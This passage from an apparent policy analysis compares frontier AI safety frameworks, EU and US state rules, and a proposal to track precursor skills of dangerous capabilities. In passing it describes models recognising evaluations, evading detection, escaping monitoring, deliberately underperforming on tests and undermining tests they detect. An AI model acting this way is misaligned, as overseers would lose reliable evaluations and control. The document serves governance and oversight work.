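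METR's (2025) template for compliant frameworks has a section for these estimates, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has none. That document is only the public summary of what OpenAI prepares under the Code, so the EU's AI Office may have a forecast that the public does not. The office could then compare the forecast with events, but outsiders can't. A public record of how accurate a company's forecasts were would be one of the easiest ways to judge how well it understands its own progress.

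The Code's safety margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. OpenAI's example of a margin is its practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. This covers measurement error but not improvements after the test. METR's later version of its template (2025) also ties the margin to the level of uncertainty.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A developer that finds none must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. OpenAI's summary says only that the company "may" seek outside input, for example to stress-test safeguards on models "approaching or reaching" a new tier. The Code's exceptions could explain the difference, but the summary doesn't mention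 that outside evaluation is otherwise required.

The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 operations, regardless of how dangerous the model is. The AI Office learns which risk tier the model has reached from a report due around the time of release.

California law requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and to follow it. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that called a model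 "below" when its own staff had shown otherwise could break the law, but one that interpreted "meaningful" generously probably would not.

Because California's law holds developers to whatever their frameworks contain, it can discourage them from including alert thresholds. A developer that includes one takes on a duty to respond when a model passes it, which a competitor without one avoids. New York's act has the same weakness, though it sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days.

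### Tracking the skills that come before a dangerous capability

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) summarises a proposal for warning marks that every developer could use, so that companies and legislators would not have to invent their own. A precursory capability is a component skill that a model needs in order to have a dangerous capability. For example, a model that cannot recognise that it has overseers cannot set out to deceive them. Experts would arrange the components of each dangerous capability in zones, from basic skills to those just short of a "red line".

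Developers would tell a government institute, such as the UK's AISI or the EU's AI Office, as soon as they found one of these skills in a model, and before releasing the model. The institute would treat the information as more sensitive the closer the zone was to the red line, and could classify it. It would alert its counterparts in other countries if they could keep the information secure. By contrast, Google aims to inform governments once a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Under that policy, Google might tell a government nothing while a model was still approaching the level.

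Pistillo would also have the companies' frameworks treat the components as triggers. If a model plausibly had a listed skill and the developer could not make a safety case, the developer would pause development or deployment.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, which the company calls exploratory, already resemble a ladder of components. At the lowest tier, a model can understand that it is being evaluated if prompted. At the next, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluations. At the highest, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. Other developers could use the same ladder, as the proposal intends, but none is currently required to.

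### Whether this would make "approaching" checkable

A shared list of component skills would make the rating much more definite. Two testers can check and agree on whether "the model has five of the six listed skills", whereas "the model may reach the level before the next assessment" depends on a forecast. Tests of single skills are also quicker than trials of the whole capability, so an outside evaluator could run many within a few weeks.

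The count would measure how close a model's capabilities are to the threshold but not how soon models might reach it, so the zones would have to be combined with a forecast like the one the EU Code requires.

Testing a capability's components separately also creates more chances to miss a skill the model has. Suppose a capability has six necessary components, and each test wrongly fails a capable model 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a model with all six skills will appear to lack at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. At an error rate of 20%, the figure is 74%. A developer that treated any missing component as proof of safety would often misjudge such a model. Giving the model a second, independent test of each skill it failed would cut the 26% to about 1.5%, but this would not help if the model was deliberately underperforming.

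The definition works better for thresholds that require a model to act alone, because a missing skill then stops it. When a threshold concerns uplift, the user can supply the missing skill, and there may be several routes to the same weapon, so hardly any single skill is necessary. A model with three components could be more dangerous when used by a biologist than a model with five used by a beginner.

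Pistillo discusses the more practical objection that nobody understands capabilities well enough to list their components, and that models change too fast for such a list to stay accurate. Experts might never agree on the components, and an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. RepliBench scores rose so much between early 2023 and summer 2025 that a standard begun in early 2023 could have been out of date when it was published. Agreeing on what "meaningful" assistance is might be easier than breaking every capability into parts.

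He replies that companies could start with the components they already agree on, working through the Frontier Model Forum, and develop a formal standard later. In the same way, a consortium developed SERT, a standard for measuring the energy efficiency of servers, before an international standard incorporated it. The reply is convincing for cyberattack, where Google has already divided real attacks into seven phases, but less convincing for biology, where researchers still disagree about whether hands-on skill is much of an obstacle.

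Early sharing also has risks. A thief could use a list of the skills a model has and lacks to judge whether its weights were worth stealing, and a developer's competitors could use it to decide where to concentrate their research. Some governments might also want the dangerous capability for themselves. Apollo's rules on secrecy reduce the first two risks but not the third. Nearly every new model would have the most basic skills, and an institute that received a notice about each of them might overlook the important ones. Limiting the duty to the zones nearest the red line would avoid this, but the warning would come later.

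Even with a perfect list, a government would have to rely on the developer's reported results unless it could test the model itself before release. Apollo Research has since argued that evaluators also need access to a model's internal workings, because a model can undermine a test that it detects. Access through an ordinary programming interface with the filters off, as recorded by the Future of Life Institute, would not let evaluators examine those workings.
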